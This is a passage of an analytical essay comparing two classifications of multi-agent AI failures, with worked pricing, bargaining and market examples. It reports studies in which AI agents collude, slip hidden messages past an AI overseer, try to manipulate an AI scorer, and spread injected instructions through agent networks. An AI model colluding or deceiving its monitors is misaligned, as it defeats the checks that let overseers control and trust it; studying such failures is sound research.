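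In another respect, the definition is narrower than ordinary usage. The hotel-booking outcome that gives 4 to A and 0 to B does not count as conflict, however bad it is for B, because it is on the frontier. Extortion may not count either if the victim pays, since the payment only transfers money to the extortionist and the outcome may well be on the frontier. The outcome is clearly off the frontier if the victim refuses and the extortionist carries out a threat that harms them both. Hammond and colleagues nevertheless list coercion and extortion in general as instances of conflict.

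Whether an outcome counts as conflict can depend on whether agents can pay one another. Suppose the payoffs in the booking game are sums of money and B can pay A. If both sent one request, they would receive 3 each, and B could then give A 1.5. A would end up with 4.5 and B with 1.5, so both would be better off than in the lopsided outcome, where A gets 4 and B gets 0. The lopsided outcome is therefore no longer on the frontier and counts as conflict, even though neither agent has behaved differently. This is an inference from the definition, and it implies that the category covers more outcomes in agent economies, where agents can easily pay one another, than in settings without payments.

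### Collusion

Hammond and colleagues define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In economics and law, it generally means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, often in breach of a law. Their definition doesn't require intent, which is hard to attribute to a simple pricing program, or illegality, since existing law may not cover what AI agents do. They also doubt that the usual distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they don't, will remain valid. Two agents may coordinate through something they share, such as the process that produced them.

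Colluding agents don't have to be competitors. Sellers that collude to keep prices high could each gain by undercutting the others, but agents with complementary interests have no such incentive to break ranks. For example, a seller's agent and the program that inspects the seller's goods might both earn more from every completed sale. This kind of collusion worries safety researchers because many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one system checking another.

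The standard example of collusion is in markets, whose efficiency comes from competition. Pricing programs can learn to collude without being told to. Miscoordination and conflict leave at least some of the agents worse off than they could have been, but colluding agents may do very well for themselves. The tree therefore has to begin with what someone outside the group wants.

### The seven risk factors

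A risk factor is a mechanism through which failures can arise, largely regardless of the agents' incentives. Hammond and colleagues list seven.

*Information asymmetries* exist when some agents know things that matter to a joint decision and others don't. Selfish agents tend to protect what they know because it gives them an advantage, so others can't take their statements at face value. The classic example is George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. To illustrate, suppose half the cars are worth 10,000 to a buyer and 8,000 to their owners, and the other half are worth 4,000 and 3,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 7,000, the average value. Owners of good cars therefore keep them, even though each sale would create a gain of 2,000.

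*Network effects* come from the connections between agents, which can turn a small local change into a large change in the whole system. If most trading agents run on the same few models, a flaw in one model can make thousands of agents at different firms misprice the same goods at once.

*Selection pressures* determine which traits survive, both in training and when developers and users choose which agents to keep. Suppose a firm keeps the bidding agents that finish furthest ahead of a rival. A move that lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the rival's by 3 hurts both but increases the agent's lead by 2, so the firm will tend to end up with agents that make such moves.

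*Destabilizing dynamics* arise when agents keep adapting to one another, which can lead to runaway feedback, endless cycles or sudden shifts. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. This can happen if, for example, one bot always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more. Each round of changes then multiplies both prices by about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds.

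Problems of *commitment and trust* can prevent trades that would benefit both sides. A buying agent will not pay in advance if an anonymous seller could disappear with the money. Binding commitments would solve this, but they can also make threats more effective. Ransomware, for instance, works better if the attacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

*Emergent agency* means that a group of agents has goals or capabilities that none of its members has. A set of pricing programs might behave like a cartel with a plan, although each program only adjusts one shop's prices. Hammond and colleagues call this factor quite speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

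*Multi-agent security* covers attacks that depend on there being many agents. Attackers can divide a task among agents that each look harmless. Agents are also targets. For example, a seller could trick a buying agent into revealing the highest price its user would pay.

Hammond and colleagues keep these factors separate from the three failures because the same factor can lead to different failures. Private information, for example, can make two agents of the same firm miscoordinate or two rivals fight. Several factors may also contribute to one failure, as when private information starts a conflict, the agents' reactions escalate it, and a lack of trust prevents a truce. A combined list would have to repeat most factors under each type of failure. For some security problems, the agents' objectives may hardly matter.

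The seven factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not present the list as complete. Hammond's 2023 talk included an eighth factor, problems with training data, which the published version mostly treats as a source of selection pressure.

### Cases that fit none of the three types

Hammond and colleagues illustrate their classification with 13 case studies. They classify one as miscoordination, five as conflict and two as collusion, and list only risk factors for the other five.

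| Case | What happened | Risk factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten news | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 articles eight times, and correct answers to questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% | Information asymmetries, network effects |
| Infectious attacks | One manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents | Network effects, multi-agent security |
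| 2010 Flash Crash | The US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes | Network effects, destabilizing dynamics |
| Combined models | A capable model and a less restricted one produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts together, but in under 3% alone | Emergent agency, multi-agent security |
| Attacks on an overseer | A model that expected another AI to score its film reviews tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases | Multi-agent security |

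They explain that many multi-agent failures do not come from agents competently pursuing their objectives. Some come from incompetence or vulnerability, which they discuss under the risk factors. This explanation fits the rewritten news well, since the model failed to preserve the facts. It also fits the infectious attacks, since an agent that passes on malicious instructions is vulnerable whatever its objective.

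The Flash Crash is harder to explain this way. According to later studies that Hammond and colleagues cite, high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but did not cause it. That sounds more like competent pursuit of profit than incompetence. If the traders could all have done better by behaving differently, the crash would meet the definition of conflict.

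However one interprets that case, the three types do not cover all multi-agent failures. An operator who checked only for miscoordination, conflict and collusion could not classify five of the thirteen cases. The risk factors are therefore as necessary to the classification as the decision tree.

### The exclusion of single-agent alignment

Hammond and colleagues deliberately leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. This excludes alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the values and preferences of whoever it works for. They argue that solving alignment, though important, would not be enough, because even capable agents that are each aligned with their own users can produce disastrous results together.

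As a result, the decision tree takes the agents' objectives as given. If a buying agent pursues a poor substitute for what its user wants, the tree classifies only what happens when that agent interacts with others, not the error in its objective. Collusion is a partial exception, because the agents' shared objective may be what makes their cooperation unwanted.

### How the failures change as agents become more capable

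Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which may even get worse. Greater skill helps agents reach a goal they share, but it also helps them pursue objectives that conflict with what others want. A better negotiator can hold out for more, and better colluders are harder to catch. Capable agents could also reduce conflict, for instance by monitoring agreements or finding compromises that people had missed.

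Experiments so far support the warning about collusion better than the hope about miscoordination. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models from different developers can coordinate without prior agreement. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. The light earns the pair 10 points if both use the same code, but they can't agree beforehand whether "on" means cat or dog. If each picks a code at random, they earn 0 on average. Strangers therefore do best to remove the wall and take a certain 5 points.

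Leading models often missed this. In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to usually mean cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to naturally mean dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe plan, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with roughly a trillion parameters, did not. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but it made some smaller models coordinate worse. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same written set of general coordination principles, the agents consistently chose the safe plan.

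The players in this game cannot talk, and Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to last longest where communication is difficult. But agents can also fail to coordinate when they can communicate freely. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximize their total revenue. Each task required information that other agents held, and asking for it or sharing it carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a perfect team would, compared with 50% for its weaker relative o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General capability hardly predicted performance across eight models (the correlation was 0.16), though that is too few models to rule out a moderate link.

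Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered all requests for information, o3 reached 95% of the perfect score. When a program made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached only 15%. So o3 could do the work, but its copies withheld information from one another.

This result complicates the argument that the type of failure determines the remedy. All ten agents had the same instructions, so their failure looks like miscoordination, which, according to *Institutional AI*, standards should reduce. Explicit instructions about when to ask and share helped models that had trouble carrying out the task. But models that withheld information needed an incentive, and a small bonus for sharing improved their results. The agents' real objectives may never have been identical, but in that case an operator has to identify the type of failure from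 the agents' behavior, not their instructions.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are better at avoiding conflict. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step cooperated less in public goods games, where each player gains by letting the others contribute. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), stronger models can make collective outcomes worse when resources are scarce. But in Anthropic's experiment with agents that sabotaged one another's software, the more capable Mythos 5 reached a truce far more often than older models.

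Several results suggest that more capable models are more likely to collude. In tests that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 slipped hidden messages past an AI overseer in 26% of attempts and GPT-3.5 in 18%, while GPT-2 showed no such ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also reports that the risk of collusion rises with capability. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), a study of simulated markets with two or three sellers, all three frontier models kept prices above the competitive level, whereas some smaller open models undercut each other destructively. The two groups differ in more than capability, so capability alone may not explain the difference in pricing.

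## How the categories of the two classifications correspond

The two classifications overlap, but their categories don't match one to one. The sellers that kept prices high are an obvious case of collusion in the incentive classification, but have no obvious place among Manheim's five categories. The electricity users that drained their shared reserve fit both classifications, under different names.

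### The published comparison

Hammond and colleagues compare the two approaches directly, but only in three sentences of their related-work survey. They write that overoptimization can make a system behave in ways its designers did not intend when inputs are improbable, the regime changes, measurements contain errors, or the system's internal model is inaccurate. They find this approach helpful for understanding some of their risk factors, but say it does not neatly capture all of them.

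The four situations roughly match Manheim's four single-agent failures (model insufficiency, regime change, regressional and causal, in that order). The remark therefore applies more to those failures than to the five multi-agent categories he built on them. It also covers only the risk factors, not miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and Hammond and colleagues do not say which factors fit. Elsewhere they cite Manheim, among several others, for the claim that aligning each agent with its own user will not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. That claim is about incentives and would hold even if every agent had a perfect metric.

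No other direct comparison seems to exist. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain foundation, summarizes the classification by Hammond and colleagues, but only to support a separate list of six obstacles to agent economies.

Manheim writes that the failures he describes could be expressed in game-theoretic notation, but that this would require a more detailed description of the system and the interactions than his models contain. He specifies what each agent wants and measures, but often not what every agent could have done or what each would have received. Anyone who translates a category into incentives has to supply these missing details, and different details can lead to different labels. The correspondences in the following table are inferred from the definitions and appear in neither paper.

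### From overoptimization to incentives

| Manheim's category | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion | Nearest risk factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental steering | If the agents have the same goal | If their goals only overlap | No | Destabilizing dynamics, network effects |
| Coordination failure | If the agents have the same goal | If their goals only overlap | No | Information asymmetries, commitment and trust |
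| Adversarial misalignment | No | If both agents could have done better | No | Information asymmetries, multi-agent security |
| Input spoofing and filtering | No | If both agents could have done better | No | Information asymmetries, sometimes multi-agent security |
| Goal co-option | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition | Multi-agent security |

**Accidental steering** can occur whatever the agents want, as long as several of them change a system in ways that at least one did not anticipate. In Manheim's threshold model, the agents all share one goal, so the collapse is miscoordination. He adds that closely related goals, even aligned ones, can make such failures worse. But he also gives the example of overfishing by fleets he describes as typically selfish, and Hammond and colleagues treat the depletion of a common resource as conflict. They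 cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language models managed a fishing lake, a pasture or industrial pollution. The best of the 15 models prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. In such settings, once one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more.

Researchers disagree about how to label this kind of failure. *Draining the Energy Commons* calls the overuse of the shared energy reserve a coordination failure and connects it with miscoordination. It is conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definitions, because each agent was instructed to protect its own supply. But the miscoordination label has some merit. Patient, purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve, so the difference in the agents' goals does not explain why it ran low.

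The closest risk factor is destabilizing dynamics. It includes phase transitions, in which a small change, such as the arrival of a few new agents, abruptly alters how the whole system behaves. The seventh agent in the threshold model has this effect. Network effects are a looser match. They matter when, for example, many agents run on the same model and so push the system in the same direction.

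**Coordination failure** can be either miscoordination or conflict, because the "potentially compatible" goals in its definition may be identical or may only overlap. Manheim's example of unnecessary resource contention is miscoordination, since all the agents have the same reward function. If each agent gave its own project more weight, the same bidding for resources would be conflict. The boundary between coordination failure and accidental steering is also unclear, since Manheim introduces overfishing, an example of accidental steering, as "this type of coordination failure".

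Manheim says that coordination is especially difficult when agents don't know one another's goals, which suggests a link to information asymmetries. Hammond and colleagues explain that these can ruin a negotiation because an agent that demands more risks a refusal, and it can't tell how great that risk is if it doesn't know the other's position. Suppose a seller's agent offers a dataset that is worth nothing to the seller and either 10 or 4 to the buyer, with equal probability. At a price of 9, it sells half the time and earns 4.5 on average. At a price of 3, it always sells but earns 3. The agent therefore charges 9, and half the time the two sides miss a trade that would have created a gain of 4.

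This is conflict, and it also fits the wording of Manheim's category, since the two sides clash although a sale would benefit both. It is less clearly overoptimization, because the seller's agent chose the best price it could with the information it had, and its metric, expected revenue, continued to track its goal.

The link with commitment and trust is weaker. Manheim mentions Ostrom's requirement of a reliable mechanism, and bad situations that are stable and hard to leave even for agents with shared goals. But none of his models includes whether an agent can bind itself to a promise.

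**Adversarial misalignment** is conflict only if some other outcome would have been better for both opponent and victim. This can happen in optimization theft, where the two goals need not be opposed. Suppose there are two possible states and, as in Manheim's formulas, the victim's metric is its goal plus X and the opponent's metric is its goal times X.

| State | Victim's goal | Opponent's goal | X | Victim's metric | Opponent's metric |
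| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 5 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| F | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1 |

Both agents score higher on their metrics in E, but both would be better off in F, so ending up in E is conflict. If the opponent's goal were worth only 0.5 in F, the opponent would still score higher on its metric in E, but E would also be better for it, which would put E on the Pareto frontier. The victim's loss of 2 would then not count as conflict unless the agents could pay each other, although Manheim would still count it as a failure.

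The closest risk factors are information asymmetries, because the opponent knows something about the victim's metric that the victim does not, and multi-agent security, because the opponent looks for a weakness to attack.

**Input spoofing and filtering** has the clearest counterpart among the risk factors: information asymmetries. Hammond and colleagues discuss deception under that heading and mention a seller who makes a car look better than it is, which is input spoofing. The usual motive for filtering is also to protect private information. But the risk factor is broader, since it includes the owner of a good used car who can't prove its quality, even though nobody has faked or hidden anything.

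Hammond and colleagues also cite a possible remedy for filtering. If agents can verify a disclosure, rational agents will treat silence as bad news, so those with good news have a reason to reveal it. In the earlier example, a seller refunded unhappy customers to keep them from posting reviews. A buyer's agent that can see the 100 sales and the 85 reviews can count the missing 15 as complaints and calculate that the true approval rate is 80%.

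Some spoofing is also a security problem. Hammond and colleagues list secretly corrupting the data from which other agents learn under multi-agent security.

**Goal co-option** matches only multi-agent security, because its definition concerns control of the victim's system and leaves out what anyone wants. Hammond and colleagues write that for security vulnerabilities, the agents' objectives and the desirability of cooperation may be largely irrelevant. They add in a footnote that security failures can lead to any of their three types. For example, an attacker could:

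- alter a warehouse agent so that it no longer follows the delivery plan it shares with a purchasing agent (miscoordination)
- make a bidding agent so aggressive that it starts a ruinous price war (conflict)
- rewrite two sellers' rewards so that each earns a share of the other's profit (collusion)

In each case, the incentive-based label describes a consequence of the attack, not the attack itself.

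A single attack can also move between Manheim's categories as it spreads. Hammond and colleagues describe one in which researchers changed an agent's internal parameters so that it treated false information as knowledge, which it then passed on in group chats. The attack on the first agent is goal co-option, and the false information it sends to the others is input spoofing. The structure of the network determines how far the false information travels.

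### Exactly opposed goals

Goal poisoning, Manheim's other model of adversarial misalignment, does not fit any of the three incentive-based failures. The victim's goal is *x* and the opponent's is −*x*, so the two always sum to zero. In the earlier car example, the opponent's manipulation lowered the victim's expected value by 1.2 and raised the opponent's by the same amount.

Hammond and colleagues mark this combination "not applicable" in their decision tree, and the two agents are not colluding either, so the tree does not count as a failure a case that Manheim uses to define a category of failure. Manheim looks for an agent that harms its own interests, while Hammond and colleagues look for cooperation that went wrong, and agents with exactly opposed goals have nothing to cooperate on. The two papers do not disagree about what happens to the victim.

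The gap is narrow in theory, because the parties to an economic relationship rarely have exactly opposed interests. A bet on next month's wheat price comes close, since one side's profit is the other's loss before fees. But a farmer may make such a bet to avoid the risk of a price drop, and then both sides can gain. Costs also change the classification. If the opponent spends money on finding cars that are hard to judge and the victim spends money on inspections, both would prefer the same transfer of value without the expense, so the outcome counts as conflict.

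Whether a clean swindle counts as conflict therefore depends on whether anyone wasted money on it, even if the victim loses the same amount either way. Hammond and colleagues could still describe it by its risk factor, information asymmetries.

### From incentives to overoptimization

More is missing in the other direction. Collusion has no row in the table because Manheim's models assume that agents optimize without explicit coordination or prior knowledge of one another, and he leaves out groups that coordinate to manipulate a system. He mentions collusion only in passing, when he discusses agents that pay one another, and he doesn't list it as a failure. Instead, he argues against an earlier writer on how collusion evolves, saying that the failures on his list can stop collusion from being beneficial.

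Miscoordination and conflict have counterparts in Manheim's classification, but his diagnosis does not fit every instance. It fits the two driving models trained on different national rules fairly well. Each had learned a rule that works only if other drivers follow it too, so its model was insufficient for the road it was on. The diagnosis fails for the booking agents because they will flood a reservation service with duplicate requests even when each can predict the other perfectly and measure its own payoff exactly.

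The risk factor *commitment and trust* has at most a weak counterpart in the Goodhart-based classification. A buying agent that knows a seller would disappear with the money will refuse to pay in advance. Its model of the seller is already accurate, so a better model would not make the trade happen.

*Emergent agency* has even less of a counterpart, because every metric and goal in Manheim's notation belongs to an individual agent. Hammond and colleagues imagine a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out disliked content, and together they systematically shift users' political views. This resembles accidental steering, since no single bot is trying to cause the shift. But Manheim's definition of accidental steering requires an agent that harms its own outcome, and the shift doesn't harm the bots.

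*Selection pressures* fit Manheim's five categories only partly. When a firm keeps the bidding agents that finish furthest ahead of a rival, it optimizes a metric, the lead, that can diverge from its goal, profit. But the firm is the optimizer, so this looks more like a single-agent Goodhart failure than one of the five. Manheim cites a closer match, a model in which agents compete on a metric while also pursuing a shared social goal. Over time, they evolve new strategies that together undermine the goal. He classifies this as accidental steering.

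### The $24 million book

Both papers mention the two pricing bots that drove up the price of a biology textbook on Amazon in 2011. The details come from the AI Incident Database's copy of *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post by the biologist Michael Eisen. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

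If bordeebook's price is B on one day, profnath charges 0.9983B on the next, and bordeebook then charges 1.270589 × 0.9983B, or about 1.268B. Bordeebook's price rises by about 27% a day, reaching B × 1.268ⁿ after *n* days and doubling roughly every three days, whatever the starting price. Under two such rules, prices grow without limit if the product of the multipliers is greater than 1 and shrink towards zero if it is less than 1. To prevent growth, bordeebook would have had to charge no more than about 0.17% above profnath's price.

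The price peaked on April 18. The next day, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If both sellers had kept using the same rules, bordeebook's price would have passed its old peak in another 51 days.

Neither rule was foolish by itself. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor for new copies. He thought that bordeebook probably had none and was relying on its better reviews to attract orders. It would have to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed a price well above profnath's.

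Manheim places the book-pricing case under accidental steering. It fits the definition well, because neither seller seems to have anticipated what the other's program would do. Pricing just below a competitor normally helps to win a sale, but not when both prices are in the millions. The case fits less well with the threshold model that he mentions alongside it. In that model, the agents' actions help until their total reaches a limit, whereas the book's price was growing from the first round.

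Hammond and colleagues mention the case in a footnote to their discussion of collusion in markets, as an amusing and harmless example, and refer back to it under destabilizing dynamics as a simpler counterpart to the 2010 Flash Crash. They do not say the bots colluded, and by their definition the bots did not, since neither was cooperating with the other. The outcome does meet their definition of conflict. If Eisen's guess is right, a customer's order at a normal price would have led bordeebook to buy profnath's copy and resell it, and both sellers would have made money. At prices in the millions of dollars, neither could expect a sale.

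Under the definitions, this failure is therefore a conflict, with destabilizing dynamics as the risk factor, which matches the table's entry for accidental steering among agents with different goals. The apparent disagreement comes from where Hammond and colleagues put their footnote.

Manheim uses the incident again under input spoofing. Readers of Eisen's post had suggested that someone could exploit such programs to get a discount. For example, a customer could list a nonexistent copy for $10, wait for profnath's program to drop its price to $9.98, and buy the real book. The pricing rule would be the same as before, but now someone would be deliberately exploiting it at the seller's expense.

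### Spoofing in financial markets

In finance, "spoofing" has a narrower meaning than in Manheim's category. It means placing orders and quickly canceling them so that others see demand or supply that isn't there. Manheim distinguishes this from two related tactics. He calls it adversarial misalignment when a trader provokes a price movement with genuine trades, because the market really has changed and the victim misinterprets the change. He calls it filtering when a trader hides genuine trades by making them privately. A victim may lose the same amount to any of the three tactics, even though they mislead it in different ways.

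Hammond and colleagues group such manipulation together as conflict arising from information asymmetries. In one experiment they describe, an agent trained to maximize profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled other traders about market conditions. Manheim's label for this would depend on how the agent did it, for instance whether it used genuine trades. In a second experiment, researchers adapted spoofing to evade a series of improved detectors. The adapted versions succeeded but were less effective at misleading other traders.

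This second experiment has two possible victims. The traders who believe the false orders suffer input spoofing. The operator of the detector faces adversarial misalignment, because the spoofer exploits the difference between what the detector measures and what the operator wants to stop. The detector helped even when the spoofer got around it.

The conflict label fits spoofing only if we assume that spoofing creates costs beyond the transfer itself. Suppose a spoofer takes 10 from another trader and neither has any other costs or benefits. The outcome is a pure transfer, so it is on the Pareto frontier and is not conflict. Now suppose the spoofer also spends 1 on evading detection and the victim spends 2 on checking orders. The spoofer gains 9 and the victim loses 12. Both would have preferred a plain transfer of 10, so the outcome is conflict. Real markets have plenty of such costs, so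 the label is reasonable in practice.

### Mechanism and setting

In both cases, one event can have a label from each classification because the labels describe different things. An overoptimization label describes the mechanism by which a metric or model stopped guiding an agent to its goal, while an incentive-based label describes the setting, including how far the agents' interests agree and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Neither paper proposes this reading, but it explains why most rows of the table have more than one possible entry.

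We can check this by changing one layer at a time. In the threshold model, suppose each agent cares mainly about its own share of the benefit instead of the total. The metrics, the threshold and the collapse can stay the same, but the failure changes from miscoordination to conflict. In the dataset example, suppose the seller's agent learns what the buyer would pay. The two sides' interests stay the same, but the agent can now charge slightly less than 4 when the dataset is worth 4, and the failure disappears.

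An event can also have only one of the two labels.

| | The outcome is miscoordination, conflict or collusion | The outcome is none of the three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A metric or model misleads an agent | The $24 million book | Goal poisoning between exact opponents |
| No metric or model misleads an agent | Booking agents that flood a service | An ordinary sale that benefits both sides |

*Institutional AI* places collusion in the lower left cell and attributes it to agents successfully pursuing their objectives, not to a fault in any one agent. This is true if we consider only the agents' own metrics, but an operator's metric may still be misleading the operator.

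The layers overlap somewhat because Hammond and colleagues also define their risk factors as mechanisms. Manheim's categories therefore have more in common with those factors than with the three types of failure, which would explain why Hammond and colleagues' published remark compares overoptimization with the risk factors. The two kinds of mechanism still differ in that information asymmetry, a risk factor, is a relationship between agents, while input spoofing, one of Manheim's categories, is something an opponent does to a victim's model.

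Manheim's categories also partly describe the setting. Coordination failure requires potentially compatible goals, and the three adversarial categories require an opponent. His four single-agent failures separate the layers better, because they describe only how a metric failed to track a goal. The book price case, for example, combines model insufficiency in two pricing rules with conflict between their owners.

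## Whether collusion can count as a Goodhart failure

Calling something a failure requires saying for whom it went wrong. Manheim requires an agent that harms itself, whereas collusion is a failure under the incentive classification even if every agent involved does well. The two approaches therefore differ on whose failure collusion is and on whether it is an overoptimization failure.

Manheim remarks on collusion only once, while discussing incentive payments. He says the five failures he describes can stop collusion from being beneficial, presumably to the colluders. If he means the colluders, then overoptimization can spoil collusion, and successful collusion is not an example of overoptimization.

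### Two sellers that restrict supply

Suppose two sellers offer the same good, and each chooses how many units to offer. Each unit costs 10 to produce, and the price is 100 − Q, where Q is the total number of units offered. If one seller offers *q* units, the other's most profitable response is to offer (90 − *q*)/2. When each offers 30, neither can earn more by changing only its own quantity. The price is then 40, so each seller makes a profit of 30 per unit, or 900 in total.

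If they collude, they offer 45 units in total, 22.5 each, to maximize their combined profit. In the table, consumer surplus is the total amount buyers were willing to pay minus what they actually pay. Total welfare is consumer surplus plus profit.

| | Competing | Colluding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 40 | 55 |
| Units sold | 60 | 45 |
| Sales revenue | 2,400 | 2,475 |
| Profit of each seller | 900 | 1,012.5 |
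| Combined profit | 1,800 | 2,025 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,800 | 1,012.5 |
| Total welfare | 3,600 | 3,037.5 |

Buyers lose 787.5 and the sellers gain only 225 of it. Nobody gets the remaining 562.5, which is the value of trades that no longer happen.

Neither seller has failed in Manheim's sense, since each earns 112.5 more than before. The buyers are worse off, but they have not failed either, because his definition requires the agent's own behaviour to cause the harm. A buying agent that pays 55 for something worth 60 to its user has still made a good purchase.

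Manheim's definition does apply if the sellers cut output too far. If each offers only 10 units, the price rises to 80 and each earns 700, less than under competition. As long as they offer equal quantities, both sellers earn more than under competition at any price between 40 and 70, and less at any price above 70. Buyers are also worse off at 80 than at 55, but only the sellers' loss makes this a failure by his definition.

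Language models sometimes make this mistake. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets in which four sellers set prices. A monopolist would have charged 2.05. When Google's Gemini ran all four sellers, 4 of 20 markets got stuck at 3.00, where each seller made less than half the profit it would have made under competition. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. But according to Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 14 times as much. Manheim's definition fits these four markets well, because the agents misunderstood their market and lost money as a result. It does not fit the other 16, in which the sellers kept prices high and made close to a monopolist's profit.

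### Treating the operator as the optimizer

One can argue that collusion is a Goodhart failure of the market's operator, not of a seller. Manheim's paper gives this some support. Before listing his five categories, he describes agents that frustrate a regulator's goals, such as Enron in the electricity market, and calls this an important class of manipulation. Enron did well, while the procedure that set electricity prices stopped working as intended.

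Suppose the operator wants high total welfare but cannot observe consumer surplus, so it judges the market by the sellers' combined profit. Let *m*, which is 90 here, be the difference between the highest price any buyer would pay and the unit cost. When the two sellers compete, their combined profit is 2*m*²/9 and total welfare is 4*m*²/9. Welfare is therefore exactly twice profit, whatever the demand or cost, so an operator that had only seen competing sellers would have strong reason to trust this metric.

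The operator then tries several sets of pricing agents and keeps the most profitable one. If one set colludes, its profit is 2,025 instead of 1,800. Past data would lead the operator to expect welfare of 4,050, but it is 3,037.5, lower than before. The relationship between profit and welfare held for competing sellers but stopped holding when selection favoured a different kind of behaviour, which Manheim calls regime change. The operator would have made the same mistake using sales revenue, which matters because many platforms earn a commission on sales.

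On this reading, collusion can be a Goodhart failure, and a serious one, since the operator has selected for the behaviour it should have prevented. But the argument depends on the choice of metric. If the operator could measure welfare perfectly, it would see the drop from 3,600 to 3,037.5, but each seller would still earn 112.5 more by colluding. So overoptimization can explain why an operator overlooks or even encourages collusion, but not why the sellers collude.

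No operator has a perfect measure of welfare, because nobody can directly observe what buyers would have been willing to pay, so a misleading metric will often contribute to the failure. But an imperfect metric does not have to mislead. The number of units sold is also a crude measure of welfare, and it would have dropped from 60 to 45.

One could also argue that collusion is a Goodhart failure because profit is itself a proxy. Societies let firms pursue profit largely because this tends to serve buyers when firms compete. The argument holds when a single designer sets all the agents' objectives, as in a simulation or a firm's internal market. A designer who tells every agent to maximize profit has chosen a bad metric, and rewarding the sellers for total welfare instead would remove their reason to restrict supply. In an open marketplace, however, the sellers' owners choose the objectives,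 and they want profit itself.

### Collusion when the goal is known exactly

*COLOSSEUM*, a set of tests for collusion among language-model agents, shows what happens when the designer's goal and metric are the same. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, gave teams of agents a shared task: scheduling hospital patients, assigning software jobs or arranging meetings. A formula F scores every combination of the agents' choices. A group of at least two agents counts as colluding if its choices lower the team's score by at least some amount Δ:

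F(x*) − F(x_S, x_R) ≥ Δ

Here x* is the best combination or, in practice, the result of normal operation. x_S is the colluding group's choices, and x_R is the rest of the team's. Nakamura and colleagues call the shortfall "regret". They describe a colluding agent as if it were maximizing (1 − λ)F + λF_c, where F_c is the group's hidden objective and λ is the weight the agent gives it. At λ = 0 the agent works only for the team, and at λ = 1 only for the hidden objective.

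The designer's metric is correct in this set-up because F is the goal. Agents can still collude if a group of them gives weight to another objective. This supports the conclusion from the two-seller market that a correct metric does not prevent collusion.

Collusion may not show up even in a correct measure of the total. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues instructed some groups of agents to favour themselves. When such a group included the agent that distributed shared supplies, the whole team's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 (0 is the best possible result), about the same as that of honest teams. Yet the colluding agents usually had less regret than their teammates, so Nakamura and colleagues also measure a group's advantage, which is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the group.

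Those groups were following instructions. To test whether agents would collude without being told to, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel but did not instruct them to use it for their own benefit. The pair's advantage rose with 11 of the 19 models tested. If the channel had no effect, chance alone would raise the advantage in about half the models, so this count is weak evidence. When they told the pair to maximize its own combined reward, the advantage rose with 15 of the 19 models, which would be unlikely by chance. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues note that they cannot fully separate this effect from that of secrecy.

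### Evidence from pricing agents

Pricing software appears to have raised real prices long before language models could run a shop. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. In 2020, Assad and colleagues estimated that adoption had increased margins by 28% in local markets with two competing stations. In the version published in 2024, as Lee summarizes it, margins rose only after both stations had adopted the software. If the software were just better at finding profitable prices, one would expect a single adopter to benefit too. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations, though it does not show how.

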